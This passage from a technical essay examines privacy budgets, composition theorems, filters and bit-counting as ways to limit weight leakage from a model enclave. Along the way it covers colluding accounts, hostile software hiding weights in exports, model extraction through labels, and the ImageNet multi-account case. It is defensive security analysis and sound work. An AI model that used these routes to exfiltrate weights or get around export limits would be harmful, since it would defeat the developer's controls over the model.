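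The designer fixes a total ε and divides it among the queries, which Steinke calls "privacy budgeting". A query that gets a larger share needs less noise. With a total of ε = 1 and 100 counts to release, basic composition allows ε = 0.01 for each count, which requires noise with a scale of 100.

### Advanced composition

Basic composition assumes that every answer gives away as much as it possibly can, and in the same direction. Advanced composition gives a smaller total for long series of queries, in exchange for a small extra chance of failure, δ′. For k queries with the same ε and δ,

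total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k × ln(1/δ′)) and total δ = kδ + δ′

For 100 queries at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, simple addition gives a total ε of 10. With δ′ set to one in a million, the first term of the advanced formula is 1.05 and the second is 5.26, so the total ε is about 6.3.

| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Total by simple addition | Total by advanced composition, δ′ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
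| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 |

For fewer than 35 such queries, simple addition gives the smaller total. From 35 on, the other method gives the smaller total by a growing margin, though both totals soon become too large to offer much protection. Even a total of 6.3 can multiply the odds by about 550, which in the worst case would raise a suspicion from 1 percent to 85 percent.

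The saving comes from random noise partly cancelling out. Steinke considers k counts with Laplace noise, where one person's record raises every count by 1. The loss reaches its maximum only if all k noise values are in the same direction, which has probability 2^−k. For 100 counts, that is less than one in 10^30.

Suppose each query asks whether a person's record is in the data, and the yes-or-no answer is right 52.5 percent of the time, which is the most informative answer that ε = 0.1 allows. Each right answer adds 0.1 to the evidence for the truth, and each wrong one subtracts 0.1. On average, 52 or 53 of 100 answers are right, so the net evidence averages only about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The first term of the formula covers this average, which grows in proportion to k, the number of answers. The second covers the chance that the answers reveal unusually more than the average,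 an effect that grows only with the square root of k.

In *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, Murtagh and Vadhan (2015) found that the advanced formula still gives totals about 30 to 40 percent higher than the best possible bound. For the 100 queries above, the best possible total is about 4.8. When every query has a different ε, the exact formula is a sum over all subsets of the queries, or 2^100 terms for 100 queries, so in practice software approximates the total numerically.

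### Groups of records

The definition protects one record, but several records may belong together, such as those of a family. If two datasets differ in k records, somebody can get from one to the other by changing one record at a time. Each step multiplies the probabilities by at most e^ε, so the loss for the whole group is at most kε. This is group privacy. Vadhan and Wang also give the rule for δ, which grows to

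δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

At ε = 0.1, a family of five has a loss of 0.5, or a factor of 1.65. A group of 100 has a loss of 10. Simple addition gives the same total for 100 queries, but advanced composition cannot reduce the group's loss, because a single release contains only one draw of noise and nothing cancels out. If 100 people join the count together, it rises by 100, which noise with a scale of 10 cannot hide. The OpenDP lecture puts the largest group that gets useful protection at around 1/ε records, or ten here. This limit matters a great deal if the secret is a file of weights, where a small change to the model may alter billions of numbers.

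### Filters and odometers

The advanced formula requires fixing the number of queries and the ε of each one before the first query runs. Researchers who work for months cannot do that, because they might want a rough answer first and a precise one later, or might stop when they find what they were looking for.

In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) describe an analyst who keeps asking for noisy counts until one exceeds a threshold. Nobody can say beforehand how many counts this will take, so no fixed ε describes it. They propose two accounting tools for such cases.

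A privacy filter is a stopping rule with a preset budget. Before each query, the software computes what the total privacy loss would be if the query ran. It allows the query if that total stays within the budget, and otherwise halts. Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, note that the software may instead refuse the query and let the analyst try a smaller one. They add that the software must be able to verify each query's ε, for example from a checked label attached to the program.

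A privacy odometer reports a running upper limit on the privacy loss so far, without a total set in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its readings are correct. This suits an organisation that wants to track its privacy loss before deciding on a budget.

For basic composition, both devices can easily be built by adding up the values of ε and δ as they come. Rogers and colleagues prove that this is valid even if the analyst chooses each value along the way. Putting those values into the advanced formula is not valid, because the formula allows a δ′ chance of failure at the end of a series whose length was fixed in advance. An analyst who watches the evidence accumulate can stop when it happens to be unusually strong, and so has many chances to find a failure.

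An odometer has to be right at every such moment, so its readings must be somewhat higher. Rogers and colleagues prove that some of this excess is unavoidable, but their odometer exceeds the advanced formula by a factor of at most √(log log n) for a dataset of n records, or about 1.6 for a million records. The gap disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/n, and δ should be that small anyway. A filter has to enforce only one preset limit, and theirs matches the advanced formula apart from constant factors.

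Those constants mattered in practice. For the 100 queries at ε = 0.1, the 2016 filter would need a budget of about 8.7, not much better than simple addition. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed nearly all of this penalty. Their filter allows pure differentially private queries as long as

√(2 × ln(1/δ) × Σεᵢ²) + ½Σεᵢ² ≤ total ε

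where the sums include the query about to run. The same 100 queries now need a budget of 5.76. This matches the sharpest standard version of advanced composition, in which the analyst has to fix every ε beforehand. So researchers can choose their values of ε as they go at almost no extra cost.

With this formula, the ledger adds up the squares of the ε values instead of the values themselves, so one query at ε = 0.2 uses as much of the budget as four at 0.1. A budget of 5.76 corresponds to a sum of squares of 1. A researcher who has made 50 queries at 0.1 has reached a sum of 0.5, and could use the remaining half on 50 more such queries, 12 queries at 0.2, or 200 at 0.05.

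### Two ways to get a filter wrong

A designer might want to subtract the actual loss from the privacy budget, since it is often much smaller than the worst case. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) shows that this can allow far more releases. In one of its constructions, each release has only a small chance θ of revealing anything. A filter that uses the outputs can stop at the first release that reveals something, after about 1/θ releases. If the filter uses only the record of which programs ran, it must stop within a fixed number of releases, however small θ is.

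But when the software stops because of what an output revealed, the stop also reveals information. Taylor and colleagues show that natural-looking stopping rules of this kind can break the guarantee. The filters of Rogers and Whitehouse avoid this problem because they use only the declared values of ε and δ. Anyone who has seen the earlier queries and answers could work out whether a filter will refuse the next query, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the data.

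A subtler mistake comes from exact accounting. Instead of a single ε, modern software can track a whole curve for each query, which gives the lowest rate of missed detections an attacker can achieve at each rate of false alarms. The obvious filter, which combines the curves of the queries so far and stops before the combined curve crosses a preset limit, is not valid in general. Tran, Koskela and colleagues proved this in *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026), and Regehr, Hu and colleagues proved it independently in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026).

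It can fail with just two queries. Suppose the analyst can choose between two programs for the second query, one that leaks more to an attacker who tolerates few false alarms and one that leaks more to an attacker who tolerates many. Either choice would keep the combined curve within the limit, but an analyst who chooses based on the first answer can get a mixture that is worse than either. Tran and colleagues show that this can happen with a type of noise common in private machine learning.

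Regehr and colleagues prove that when the budget is an (ε, δ) pair, the true values exceed it by at most a factor that grows like a power of a logarithm in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. Filters that add up a single number per query remain safe for several common definitions, including pure differential privacy and the version based on Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. A ledger that has to stay correct for months can therefore use a simple sum, although the total will slightly overstate the privacy loss.

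### Several analyses at once

The results so far treat each query as a single question with a single answer. Some tools instead answer a long series of questions and store secret random numbers between answers. The sparse vector technique, for example, compares many counts with one noisy threshold, which stays secret. Several researchers may use such tools at the same time, and each may use an answer from one tool to choose the next question for another.

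It is not obvious that the losses still add up in the same way. Vadhan and Wang point to a warning from cryptography. Standard zero-knowledge proofs let somebody prove a fact without revealing anything else, but they can reveal more when one prover runs several at once.

For pure differential privacy, Vadhan and Wang prove that interleaving conversations adds no privacy loss. For any two neighbouring inputs, a simulator can reproduce an entire conversation from a single noisy bit indicating which input is the real one. The bit is right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and the simulator needs no further access to the data, whatever the analyst asks. So k conversations need only k noisy bits, and the rest is processing of those bits, which cannot increase the loss even if the questions are asked in a different order.

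When δ was above zero, their bound was weaker, allowing a total δ of up to e^ε times the simple sum, where ε is the total loss. At a total ε of 6.3, that factor is more than 500. They left open whether it could be removed. Lyu (2022), in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy*, and Vadhan and Zhang (2023) removed it by showing that the same limits apply to interleaved conversations as to separate ones.

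Haney and colleagues then proved that every valid filter or odometer for single-answer queries also works for interleaved conversations, even if analysts start new ones along the way and choose each ε in light of earlier results. This suits the enclave, where many researchers run overlapping projects for months and read one another's findings.

The theorem requires one filter to cover all the conversations. If every researcher has a separate filter, each total is correct only for that person, and colluding accounts are equivalent to one analyst with all their queries. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) proves this equivalence for document-search services. Losses also don't expire, so a system that refills its budget every month limits the loss per month but not the loss over its lifetime.

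## Whether a privacy budget can bound the leakage of weights

Differential privacy offers filters, odometers and composition theorems that could keep a ledger correct for months. Whether that ledger would protect a model depends on what ε measures when the secret is a file of weights rather than a table of people. For most exports, ε gives either an empty guarantee or a less efficient version of the count of bits. But a privacy budget can protect some short secrets that a count of bits cannot, and one ledger can track both ε and bits.

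### The case for borrowing the method

An enclave guards the same secret across every export, much as a statistics office guards one dataset. Researchers choose each experiment after seeing earlier results, and the composition theorems of differential privacy allow for this. Nobody knows what a thief already has, perhaps a related public model or a description of the architecture, but a differential privacy guarantee holds whatever the thief knows. The developer also wants a provable limit on total leakage, and the composition theorems bound the total privacy loss.

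The method also looks fairer to honest researchers, because privacy loss depends on how much a result changes when the weights change. If a program never reads the weights, its output has an ε of zero, however long that output is.

Two defences against copying a model through its public interface already measure the privacy cost of users' queries. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), users have to solve a computational puzzle before they receive an answer, and the puzzle takes longer if their queries have a higher privacy cost. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) instead adds noise to the answers, and adjusts the amount based on an estimate of how much the user has learned. Both defences estimate what the answers reveal about the training data, not about the weights. *On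 the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) objects that the puzzle's difficulty is hard to set, because the scheme relies on knowing how a legitimate user behaves and almost any query could be legitimate.

Research on weight theft has measured leakage in bits instead. Rinberg and colleagues, for example, check a chatbot's replies by rerunning the model on separate, trusted hardware. For a model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced the amount of data a thief could hide in the replies to less than 0.5 percent of the original, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold.

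A search of preprints found no proposal to apply privacy accounting to exports from a weight enclave. The tests below are original analysis based on published theorems. Each test requires an export to make a different set of model pairs hard to tell apart.

### Neighbours that differ in one parameter

The closest adaptation of the original definition replaces people with parameters. Two models are then neighbours if they differ in a single parameter, and ε limits how much an export reveals about any one parameter.

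*Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) shows that differential privacy is closely equivalent to a limit on what a release reveals about one entry to someone who already knows all the others. That protection is narrow. In the running example, it would limit what a thief who already holds 999,999,999,999 of the model's parameters could learn about the last one, which is not a protection any developer needs.

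Group privacy does extend the guarantee to the whole model, with a loss of at most nε for n parameters. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, convert this into bits:

total leakage ≤ log2(e) × ε × n ≈ 1.44 × ε × n

With a trillion parameters, the limit reaches the trillion-bit payload when ε is 0.69, so at or above that value it no longer excludes a leak of the whole payload. Seven exports at ε = 0.1 each would be enough to exceed that value.

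Advanced composition cannot increase the allowance, because it needs a δ above zero, and the group-privacy formula makes δ enormous for a trillion parameters. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (De, 2011) proves that the problem is not limited to the formula. Even when δ is negligible compared with the size of the database, a release can reveal far more about the whole database than pure differential privacy would allow.

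A tighter bound holds for entries that are statistically independent. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) quotes it as 1.44 × ½ε²n bits of mutual information. At ε = 0.1, it would reduce the limit for the running example from 18 gigabytes to 0.9 gigabytes. But training adjusts all the parameters together, so they are not independent and the bound does not apply.

Counting bits gives a far stronger limit on the total leak than a privacy budget does, even where the noise barely affects the results. Suppose a researcher exports a histogram that sorts the trillion parameters into 1,000 bins by size. Changing one parameter can move it from one bin to another, which changes two counts by 1, so Laplace noise with a scale of 10 gives ε = 0.2. That noise is negligible in counts that average a billion. Group privacy then limits the leak to 289 billion bits. Without noise, the histogram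 takes up 40 bits per bin, or 40,000 bits in all, which is a limit about seven million times lower.

A privacy budget works less well for test scores. In the worst case, one parameter with an extreme value can ruin a model's answers, and hardly any evaluation program comes with a proof that this cannot happen. The noise would therefore have to hide the difference between a perfect score and zero. The same amount of noise would hide the difference between any two models, so the designer may as well ask for that stronger guarantee.

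### Any two models as neighbours

The stronger guarantee treats every pair of possible weight files as neighbours, so no export can raise the odds of one file over another by more than a factor of e^ε.

A theorem by Dwork and colleagues converts privacy loss into bits. They define max-information as the smallest number k such that no output makes any value of the secret more than 2^k times as likely as it was before. They prove that a program's max-information, taken over every possible prior belief about the secret, equals the largest log-ratio between its output probabilities on any two inputs. A program with a privacy loss of ε for every pair of models therefore has a max-information of at most 1.44ε bits. Mutual information never exceeds max-information, so the same limit applies to it.

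| Total ε, with any two models as neighbours | Limit on the leak | Equivalent in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 bits | |
| 5.5 million | 8 million bits | One megabyte |
| 555 million | 800 million bits | One researcher's monthly allowance |
| 69 billion | 100 billion bits | A tenth of the payload |
| 693 billion | 1 trillion bits | The payload |

Here ε is only a limit on leaked bits, expressed in another unit, and a total of 69 billion would be an acceptable budget for the model. That total would look far too large to anyone used to values like 0.1, which is meant to hide one person's presence in a table.

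Ordinary exports have no finite ε. Suppose a program reports whether the model scores above 80 percent on some test, and adds no noise. The probability of "yes" is 1 for one possible model and 0 for another, so no finite multiple of the second probability is as large as the first. A non-zero δ does not help, because it would have to be 1. This export adds only one bit to the count of bits, but its ε in the privacy ledger is infinite. Every noise-free chart, table or activation file that depends on the weights also has an infinite ε.

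Allowing a small δ for the noisy exports also weakens the limit on leakage. *Local Differential Privacy Is Equivalent to Contraction of Eγ-Divergence* (2021) limits mutual information when any two inputs are neighbours and δ may be above zero. The limit is a fraction of the secret's entropy, so it grows with the size of the secret. The reason is that a program can satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001 if it publishes all 16 trillion bits of the weights with a chance of one in a million and a blank page otherwise. Such a program can leak 16 million bits on average.

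### Models with and without a capability

A developer may care more about hiding a particular fact the weights reveal than about hiding the weights themselves. Pufferfish privacy, a generalisation of differential privacy, lets the designer name the facts to hide. For weights, a natural choice would be whether the model has some capability, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without help.

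For ε to mean anything, the designer would have to define "has the capability" exactly, for instance as a pass mark on a fixed test with a fixed amount of computing time. The designer would also have to list the pairs of facts that exports must not distinguish, such as "passes" and "fails". The hardest step is describing what an outsider might believe about the weights in each case. The guarantee compares the probability of an export if the model passes with its probability if the model fails, and both probabilities depend on which passing and failing models are plausible. A developer who has trained only one large model has an example from only one of the two groups.

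Under guarantees of this kind, the combined loss from two exports can also exceed the sum of their separate losses, as with R and W xor R. Let c be 1 if the model has the capability and 0 if it does not, and let k be an unrelated bit of the weights that outsiders consider equally likely to be 0 or 1. The exports "c xor k" and "k" each have a loss of zero, but together they reveal c, because k, which hid c, is part of the weights rather than fresh noise.

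Even a Pufferfish guarantee that added up across exports would leave most of the model unprotected, because it permits any export unrelated to the chosen capability. It would also obstruct much of the work outsiders come to the enclave to do. Safety evaluators often come to find out whether the model has a dangerous capability and to report the answer.

### Parts, wholes and noisy scores

Differential privacy fits all three choices poorly, for the same reason. It lets out facts about the whole dataset, such as the link between asbestos and cancer, and protects the dataset's parts. A model's custodian wants roughly the reverse: to let out particular facts, such as a score on one test or the activations for one sentence, and keep the model as a whole inside. Dwork and colleagues point out that differential privacy forbids revealing even a few bits about one individual but does not limit the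 length of the output. An export budget mainly needs to limit that length.

A defender of privacy budgets can reply that many exports are summaries, such as benchmark scores, average errors, or counts of how many prompts activate some internal feature. Researchers rarely need exact values for these, so they can tolerate noise.

A privacy budget can bound the leakage of weights, but when the whole model must be protected, rounding the answers usually gives a tighter limit for the same accuracy. Suppose a researcher exports a test score between 0 and 100. If any two models count as neighbours, Laplace noise with a typical error of one point requires ε = 100, which limits leakage to 144 bits. Rounding the score to a whole number leaves 101 possible values, or 6.7 bits, with an error of at most half a point. Noise gives the tighter limit only when each answer carries much less than one bit. A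 yes-or-no answer at ε = 0.1 adds 0.14 bits to the total instead of 1, but it is right only 52.5 percent of the time. A researcher would need thousands of such answers to see a pattern, and could instead compute the average inside the enclave and export that.

Noise is more useful for protecting short secrets, which limiting the number of exported bits cannot protect. Suppose a developer wants to hide whether the training data included a certain customer's documents, and can prove that including them changes a benchmark score by at most a tenth of a point. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of one point to each score then gives ε = 0.1 per score. After seeing ten such scores, someone who initially thought the chances were even could be at most 73 percent sure whether the documents were included. However, few people can prove how much a large model's score depends on a particular set of documents.

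Activations are poorly suited to added noise. The 16,384 numbers for one word at one stage take up 262,144 bits in the running example. If any two models are neighbours, each number might change by its full range. Laplace noise with a scale of a tenth of that range then gives a total ε of 163,840, or about 236,000 bits, which is only slightly less than the raw size. Rounding each number to ten levels is more accurate and takes about 54,000 bits. Exact quotations of the model's replies, program code and fine-tuned adapters are also unsuitable, because a few random changes can make them useless without removing most of what they reveal.

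### One ledger for short and noisy exports

The most useful thing to borrow from privacy research is probably max-information, because it can charge both rounded and noisy exports in bits.

Dwork and colleagues developed max-information for a problem in statistics. Analysts often keep part of their data in reserve to check whether a finding is real. If they check many ideas and use each result to choose the next, they end up fitting their ideas to the reserved data, which can then no longer serve as a check. Two known remedies were to add noise to the answers, as in differential privacy, and to keep the answers short. Max-information explains why both work and lets an analyst combine them.

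For a noisy export, the charge is 1.44ε bits, with ε measured between any two models. An export with at most 2^B possible values has a charge of

B + log2(1/β)

where β is a small allowed chance that the limit fails. The charges add up even if researchers choose each export after seeing the last, and so do the values of β. With a thousand exports and β at one in a trillion for each, the total chance of failure is one in a billion. Each short export then costs about 40 bits more than its size, which hardly matters for a file but multiplies the charge for a ten-bit score by five.

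The surcharge buys a limit on what almost any single transcript can reveal. If the ledger only has to limit a thief's overall chance of success, it can do without β:

chance with the exports ≤ 2^B × e^ε × chance without them

B is the total for the rounded exports and ε the total for the noisy ones. The argument extends the tree of possible histories used for the counting bound. A fork for a rounded export has at most 2^b branches, each with probability at most 1. At a fork for a noisy export, each branch is at most e^ε times as likely as for a fixed reference model, where ε is the value for that export alone, and the reference model's probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying these bounds along each path and adding the products over all the tips gives the result. Ten scores of ten bits each and a thousand noisy answers at ε = 0.1 each would together use about 244 bits of the budget.

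Dwork and colleagues also describe a way to answer many questions while revealing few bits. In their Thresholdout program, an analyst proposes a measurement, and the program compares its value on the analyst's own data and on the reserved data. If the two values are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If not, the program reveals a noisy version of the reserved value and deducts one unit from a budget. It stops answering when the budget is empty. A companion program, SparseValidate, gives exact yes-or-no answers and relies on the transcript having a short description.

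An enclave could adapt this by asking researchers to predict each result first, using a public model. Suppose the enclave checks up to 10,000 predictions, reports whether each was close enough, and stops after ten misses. There are about 2^111 possible patterns of misses, so the answers can leak at most about 111 bits. Releasing a ten-bit score for each miss adds up to 100 more. This method needs no noise, but it helps only researchers whose predictions are nearly always right.

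Researchers in quantitative information flow, which studies how much programs leak about secrets, made similar conversions earlier. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) derives limits on both mutual information and min-entropy leakage from a program's ε. Only the limit on min-entropy leakage is suitable for a budget meant to prevent theft. Dwork and colleagues warn that if an event has probability p without the exports, k bits of mutual information can raise its probability to as much as k/(2 × log2(1/p)). For a payload of a trillion bits and k of 800 million, one researcher's monthly allowance, the chance of losing the whole payload could be up to 1 in 2,500. The counting bound for the same exports limits that chance to at most 2^−999,200,000,000.

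### Keys too big to steal

In cryptography, the bounded retrieval model assumes that an attacker can get only a limited amount of data out of a computer that holds a very large secret key. If the key is a terabyte, for example, the designer might assume that hostile software on the computer can send out at most a tenth of a terabyte. That data can be the result of any computation on the key. The counting bound rests on the same assumption.

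To encrypt a message, the computer reads the bits at perhaps 500 random positions in the big key and turns them into an ordinary short key. A thief who copied a tenth of the big key knows about 50 of the 500 bits and has to guess the rest. The chance of getting all 500 bits right is 0.55^500, or about one in 2^431. A cleverer thief can compress information about all the positions into the stolen tenth, but the chance is still only about one in 2^274. Bellare and Dai (2017) made such schemes more practical by reading whole blocks instead of single bits, which greatly reduces the number of slow disk reads.

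Like a big key, a model's weights are a terabyte-sized secret behind a narrow exit, but a thief with a tenth of the weights still has something useful. A partial copy of a big key is worthless for two reasons. Its bits are random, so the known ones give no help with the missing ones, and the lock opens only with the exact bits at positions the thief could not foresee. Neither is true of weights. A thief can fill the gaps with zeros or with values from a related public model, then train the result until it works again. The 16-fold compression by Brown and colleagues shows how many of the bits a thief can do without.

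A partial copy of a model therefore has some of the value of a full copy, but nobody knows exactly how much. Brown and colleagues also study making weights harder to compress, which would make models slightly more like big keys. Until such a method works on large models, an export budget should not rely on an all-or-nothing threshold.

### PAC privacy and a secret of seven bits

PAC privacy, short for "probably approximately correct" privacy, starts from a different place. The designer specifies a probability distribution from which the secret comes and a test of whether an attacker has succeeded. The guarantee limits the attacker's chance of passing the test. If that chance is p₀ before the releases and p after them, then

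p × ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I

where I is the mutual information between the secret and the releases, in natural units of 1.44 bits. With p₀ at 50 percent, a total of 0.25 limits p to 84 percent.

In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) solved a problem in bounding how much a long-lived secret leaks to an attacker who adapts their queries. In earlier results, the bound on total leakage grew in proportion to the number of releases only if the attacker fixed all the queries in advance or the system drew a new secret for each one. For a lasting secret and an adaptive attacker, it grew with the square of the number of releases, unless the system added as much noise as a worst-case guarantee would need.

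Their system trains 128 models on different halves of the same dataset and secretly picks one to answer queries. For each query, it runs all 128 models and measures how much their answers differ, giving more weight to the models that an ideal attacker would now consider more likely to be the chosen one. It adds noise in proportion to that spread, releases the answer, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Because the noise is always adjusted to what the best possible attacker already knows, each answer adds at most a fixed amount b of information to the earlier ones, so T answers reveal at most bT in total.

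This fixes the problem with the exports R and W xor R. It is impractical for real weights, but Zhu and colleagues can calculate the charge because their secret has only 128 possible values (seven bits).

They tested the method with b = 2^−32 on six tasks, including CIFAR-10, in which a model sorts small pictures into ten classes. After a million queries, the guarantee limits an attacker's success rate at guessing whether a given picture was in the training set to 51.08 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. An attack using the best possible decision rule succeeded 49.85 percent of the time. The loss in accuracy depended heavily on what the system released.

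| Task | Accuracy without noise | Noisy class labels | Noisy confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (2 classes) | 87.2% | 85.8% | 50.2% |
| Bank marketing (2 classes) | 91.7% | 90.3% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 95.8% | 87.8% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 77.8% | 56.1% | 31.6% |
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 85.1% | 69.1% | 50.0% |
| News topics (4 classes) | 90.4% | 79.3% | 38.3% |

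Labels remain usable because the 128 models usually agree on them, and the system adds no noise when all the models agree. Confidence scores differ slightly from model to model even when the labels match, so they need so much noise that accuracy on the two-class tasks drops to the level of guessing. Activations probably vary even more between separately trained models, so the noise would likely degrade them at least as much.

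The method would be expensive to use in a weight enclave because the developer would have to train many versions of a very large model. Zhu and colleagues also leave for future work the case where a secret has too many possible values to list. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) shows that the usual noise formula is exact only when the noisy output follows a bell curve, so in other cases it can waste part of the budget. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster version for databases, which can reshuffle its possible datasets for every query and so budget each query separately. An enclave cannot reshuffle the weights that a thief is collecting, so it still needs a running total across exports.

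The more serious problem appears in another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments. They fed their CIFAR-10 system 210,000 unlabelled pictures from a public collection, kept the 84,295 labels that passed a confidence filter, and trained a new model on them from scratch. Even though the guarantee limits the total leak to less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, the new model reached 91.86 percent accuracy, better than the noisy system that labelled its training data and within four points of the noise-free one.

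The guarantee is correct, because it covers only what distinguishes one of the 128 models from the others. Zhu and colleagues count model extraction as a success only if the attacker matches the particular model in use, and they limit the chance of that to 0.98 percent after a million queries. But releasing what all 128 models have in common, including the ability to classify pictures, uses none of the privacy budget. A thief who wants a capable model and doesn't care which one is after that common part. The labels, at log2(10) bits each, come to about 700,000 bits, and a count of exported bits would have included all of them.

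## What happens when researchers pool their exports

The thousand researchers in the running example could export the payload in 38 days, but only if all their exports ended up in one place. That can happen without a conspiracy, which would be very hard to keep secret among a thousand people.

### How exports end up in one place

Researchers might agree to pool their exports. Colleagues on the same project do this every day for good reasons, but a hostile state could bribe or plant a few people at different institutions to do the same. Each person who joins such a scheme adds to the risk that somebody will reveal it.

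Researchers often post the data behind a paper, so a thief can collect their exports without their agreement or knowledge. If the researchers in the running example published a tenth of what they exported, a stranger with no account could download 10 gigabytes a month, which adds up to the size of the payload in about a year. Even if all the researchers were honest, hostile software inside the enclave might have hidden pieces of the weights in their files.

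An intruder can also steal many researchers' exports at once by breaking into a shared server that stores them. After five years, a server with all the exports of one institution's 20 researchers would hold 120 gigabytes, nearly the whole payload. If the institution deleted each export after six months, the server would never hold more than 12 gigabytes, but an intruder who kept access could still copy each new file as it arrived.

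Chatbot users' conversations have already been pooled. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes services that resell access to its model Claude and often save their customers' conversations without telling them. Some sell the conversations to AI companies. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors and used them to train its own models.

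### A coalition is one analyst with a bigger budget

A coalition is the set of people or accounts whose exports end up in one place, by whatever route. Burnat proves that k colluding accounts with n queries each are equivalent to one analyst with kn queries.

The proof has the single analyst simulate the coalition using a list of k imaginary accounts. At each step, the analyst works out which account the coalition would use next and what question it would ask, given all the answers so far, and asks that question. The answer depends on the question and the data but not on the account, so the analyst ends up with the same information as the coalition. This assumes that fresh noise is added to every answer. If some accounts shared noise, the coalition might learn less than the single analyst, but it could not learn more.

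For exports without noise, the counting bound does not depend on who received which export, so a coalition of k people who may each export B bits counts as one person with a budget of kB bits.

Burnat studied services that search a customer's private documents. Colluders gain from these services only if all their accounts can search the same documents, so a service can stop outsiders from colluding by keeping each customer's files separate. In an enclave, all researchers work on the same weights, so any group of them has something to pool.

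### Noise slows the growth

When every answer contains independent noise, the privacy loss grows more slowly than the number of accounts in the coalition, for the same reason as in advanced composition. If k accounts ask the same question and average their answers, a difference between two datasets is √k times as large relative to the noise as it is for one account.

Burnat's headline figures follow this rule. If each account has an ε of 1, ten accounts together have an ε of about 3.16, and fifty have about 7.07. However, these figures leave out a second term in his own theorem:

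joint ε ≤ √k × ε + k × ε² / ln(1/δ)

ε and δ are the values for one account. The table uses ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, and includes the running example's monthly allowance for comparison.

| Accounts | Exact exports at 100 MB each | Joint ε, first term only | Joint ε, both terms | Joint ε by simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 GB | 3.16 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 50 | 5 GB | 7.07 | 10.7 | 50 |
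| 1,000 | 100 GB | 31.6 | 104 | 1,000 |

The second term grows in proportion to k and overtakes the first at about 190 accounts, so the square root alone is a poor estimate for very large coalitions. A sharper analysis in the same paper cuts the second term to a quarter of its size, which would lower the figure for a thousand accounts to about 50. The allowed chance of failure, δ, also grows with the coalition and totals 51 in a million for fifty accounts.

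A designer who wants a fixed limit for the whole coalition can work backwards from it to a limit for each account. Counting only the first term, a joint ε of 1 for fifty accounts allows each account an ε of about 0.14. A limit in bits is stricter, since each account gets only a fiftieth of the total.

Applying the square root to exact exports would be a serious mistake. The square root applies to noisy answers because the accounts are all measuring the same thing, so the tenth answer adds little to the first nine. But ten exact files can contain ten different parts of the weights. In the running example, the square root would give a total of about 3.2 gigabytes a month for a thousand researchers, when they can actually export 100 gigabytes.

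### How much a coalition gains in practice

Burnat tested the rule on a search service that scores each document by how well it matches a query, adds Gaussian noise to the scores, and returns the best matches. The colluding accounts all sent the same query and tried to work out whether a particular document was in the collection. Their success rate is the chance that they correctly distinguish a collection with the document from one without it, so guessing gives 50 percent.

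In the simplest test, each account saw the noisy score itself and sent 10,000 queries. At ε = 4 per account, a single account succeeded 53.1 percent of the time, and 20 accounts working together succeeded 63.8 percent of the time. The margin over guessing grew 4.5-fold, almost exactly the square root of 20. The results for all 15 combinations of coalition size and ε that Burnat tried agreed with the theory to within two standard errors.

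Real users don't see scores, so another test returned only the top five documents from a collection of about 50. At ε = 16, a very weak guarantee, the success rate rose from 59.8 percent with one account to 81.4 percent with 20. The margin over 50 percent grew 3.2-fold, somewhat less than the 4.5-fold growth that the square root of 20 would give.

The gain nearly disappeared at a realistic scale. With a million text passages and the same weak guarantee, 20 accounts that saw only the top five results succeeded 53.9 percent of the time. With access to the service's internal noisy scores, they would have succeeded 58.2 percent of the time. So the theoretical limit can be far above what a coalition achieves, at least for this attack. But Burnat's service was protected by adding noise and showing only five results out of a million, while an exact file from an enclave has neither protection.

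### Thirty accounts on a test server

In a well-known case from 2015, researchers got around a per-account limit on submissions to ImageNet's yearly contest for programs that recognise what is in a photograph. The organisers kept the correct answers for the test pictures on a server, and teams could submit their programs' answers for scoring. In a notice on 19 May, ImageNet (2015) recalled that the server's page told users "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week" and announced that one group had used several accounts to exceed the limit.

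A second notice, on 2 June, identified the group as a team from the Chinese company Baidu. ImageNet's organizers counted at least 30 accounts and at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, with more than 40 of the submissions made in five days in March. On those figures, each account averaged fewer than seven submissions in 24 weeks, and the rule allowed about 48, so a check of each account's total for the whole period would have found nothing wrong.

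Each submission returned very little data, but the organisers explained that many scores together were valuable. A team that can test many slightly different programs can pick whichever happens to score best and use the test results to choose its next research direction. Thresholdout was designed to prevent this kind of overuse of reserved data. The organisers said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked Baidu to stay out of the contest for 12 months. Baidu's team apologised for what it called a mistake.

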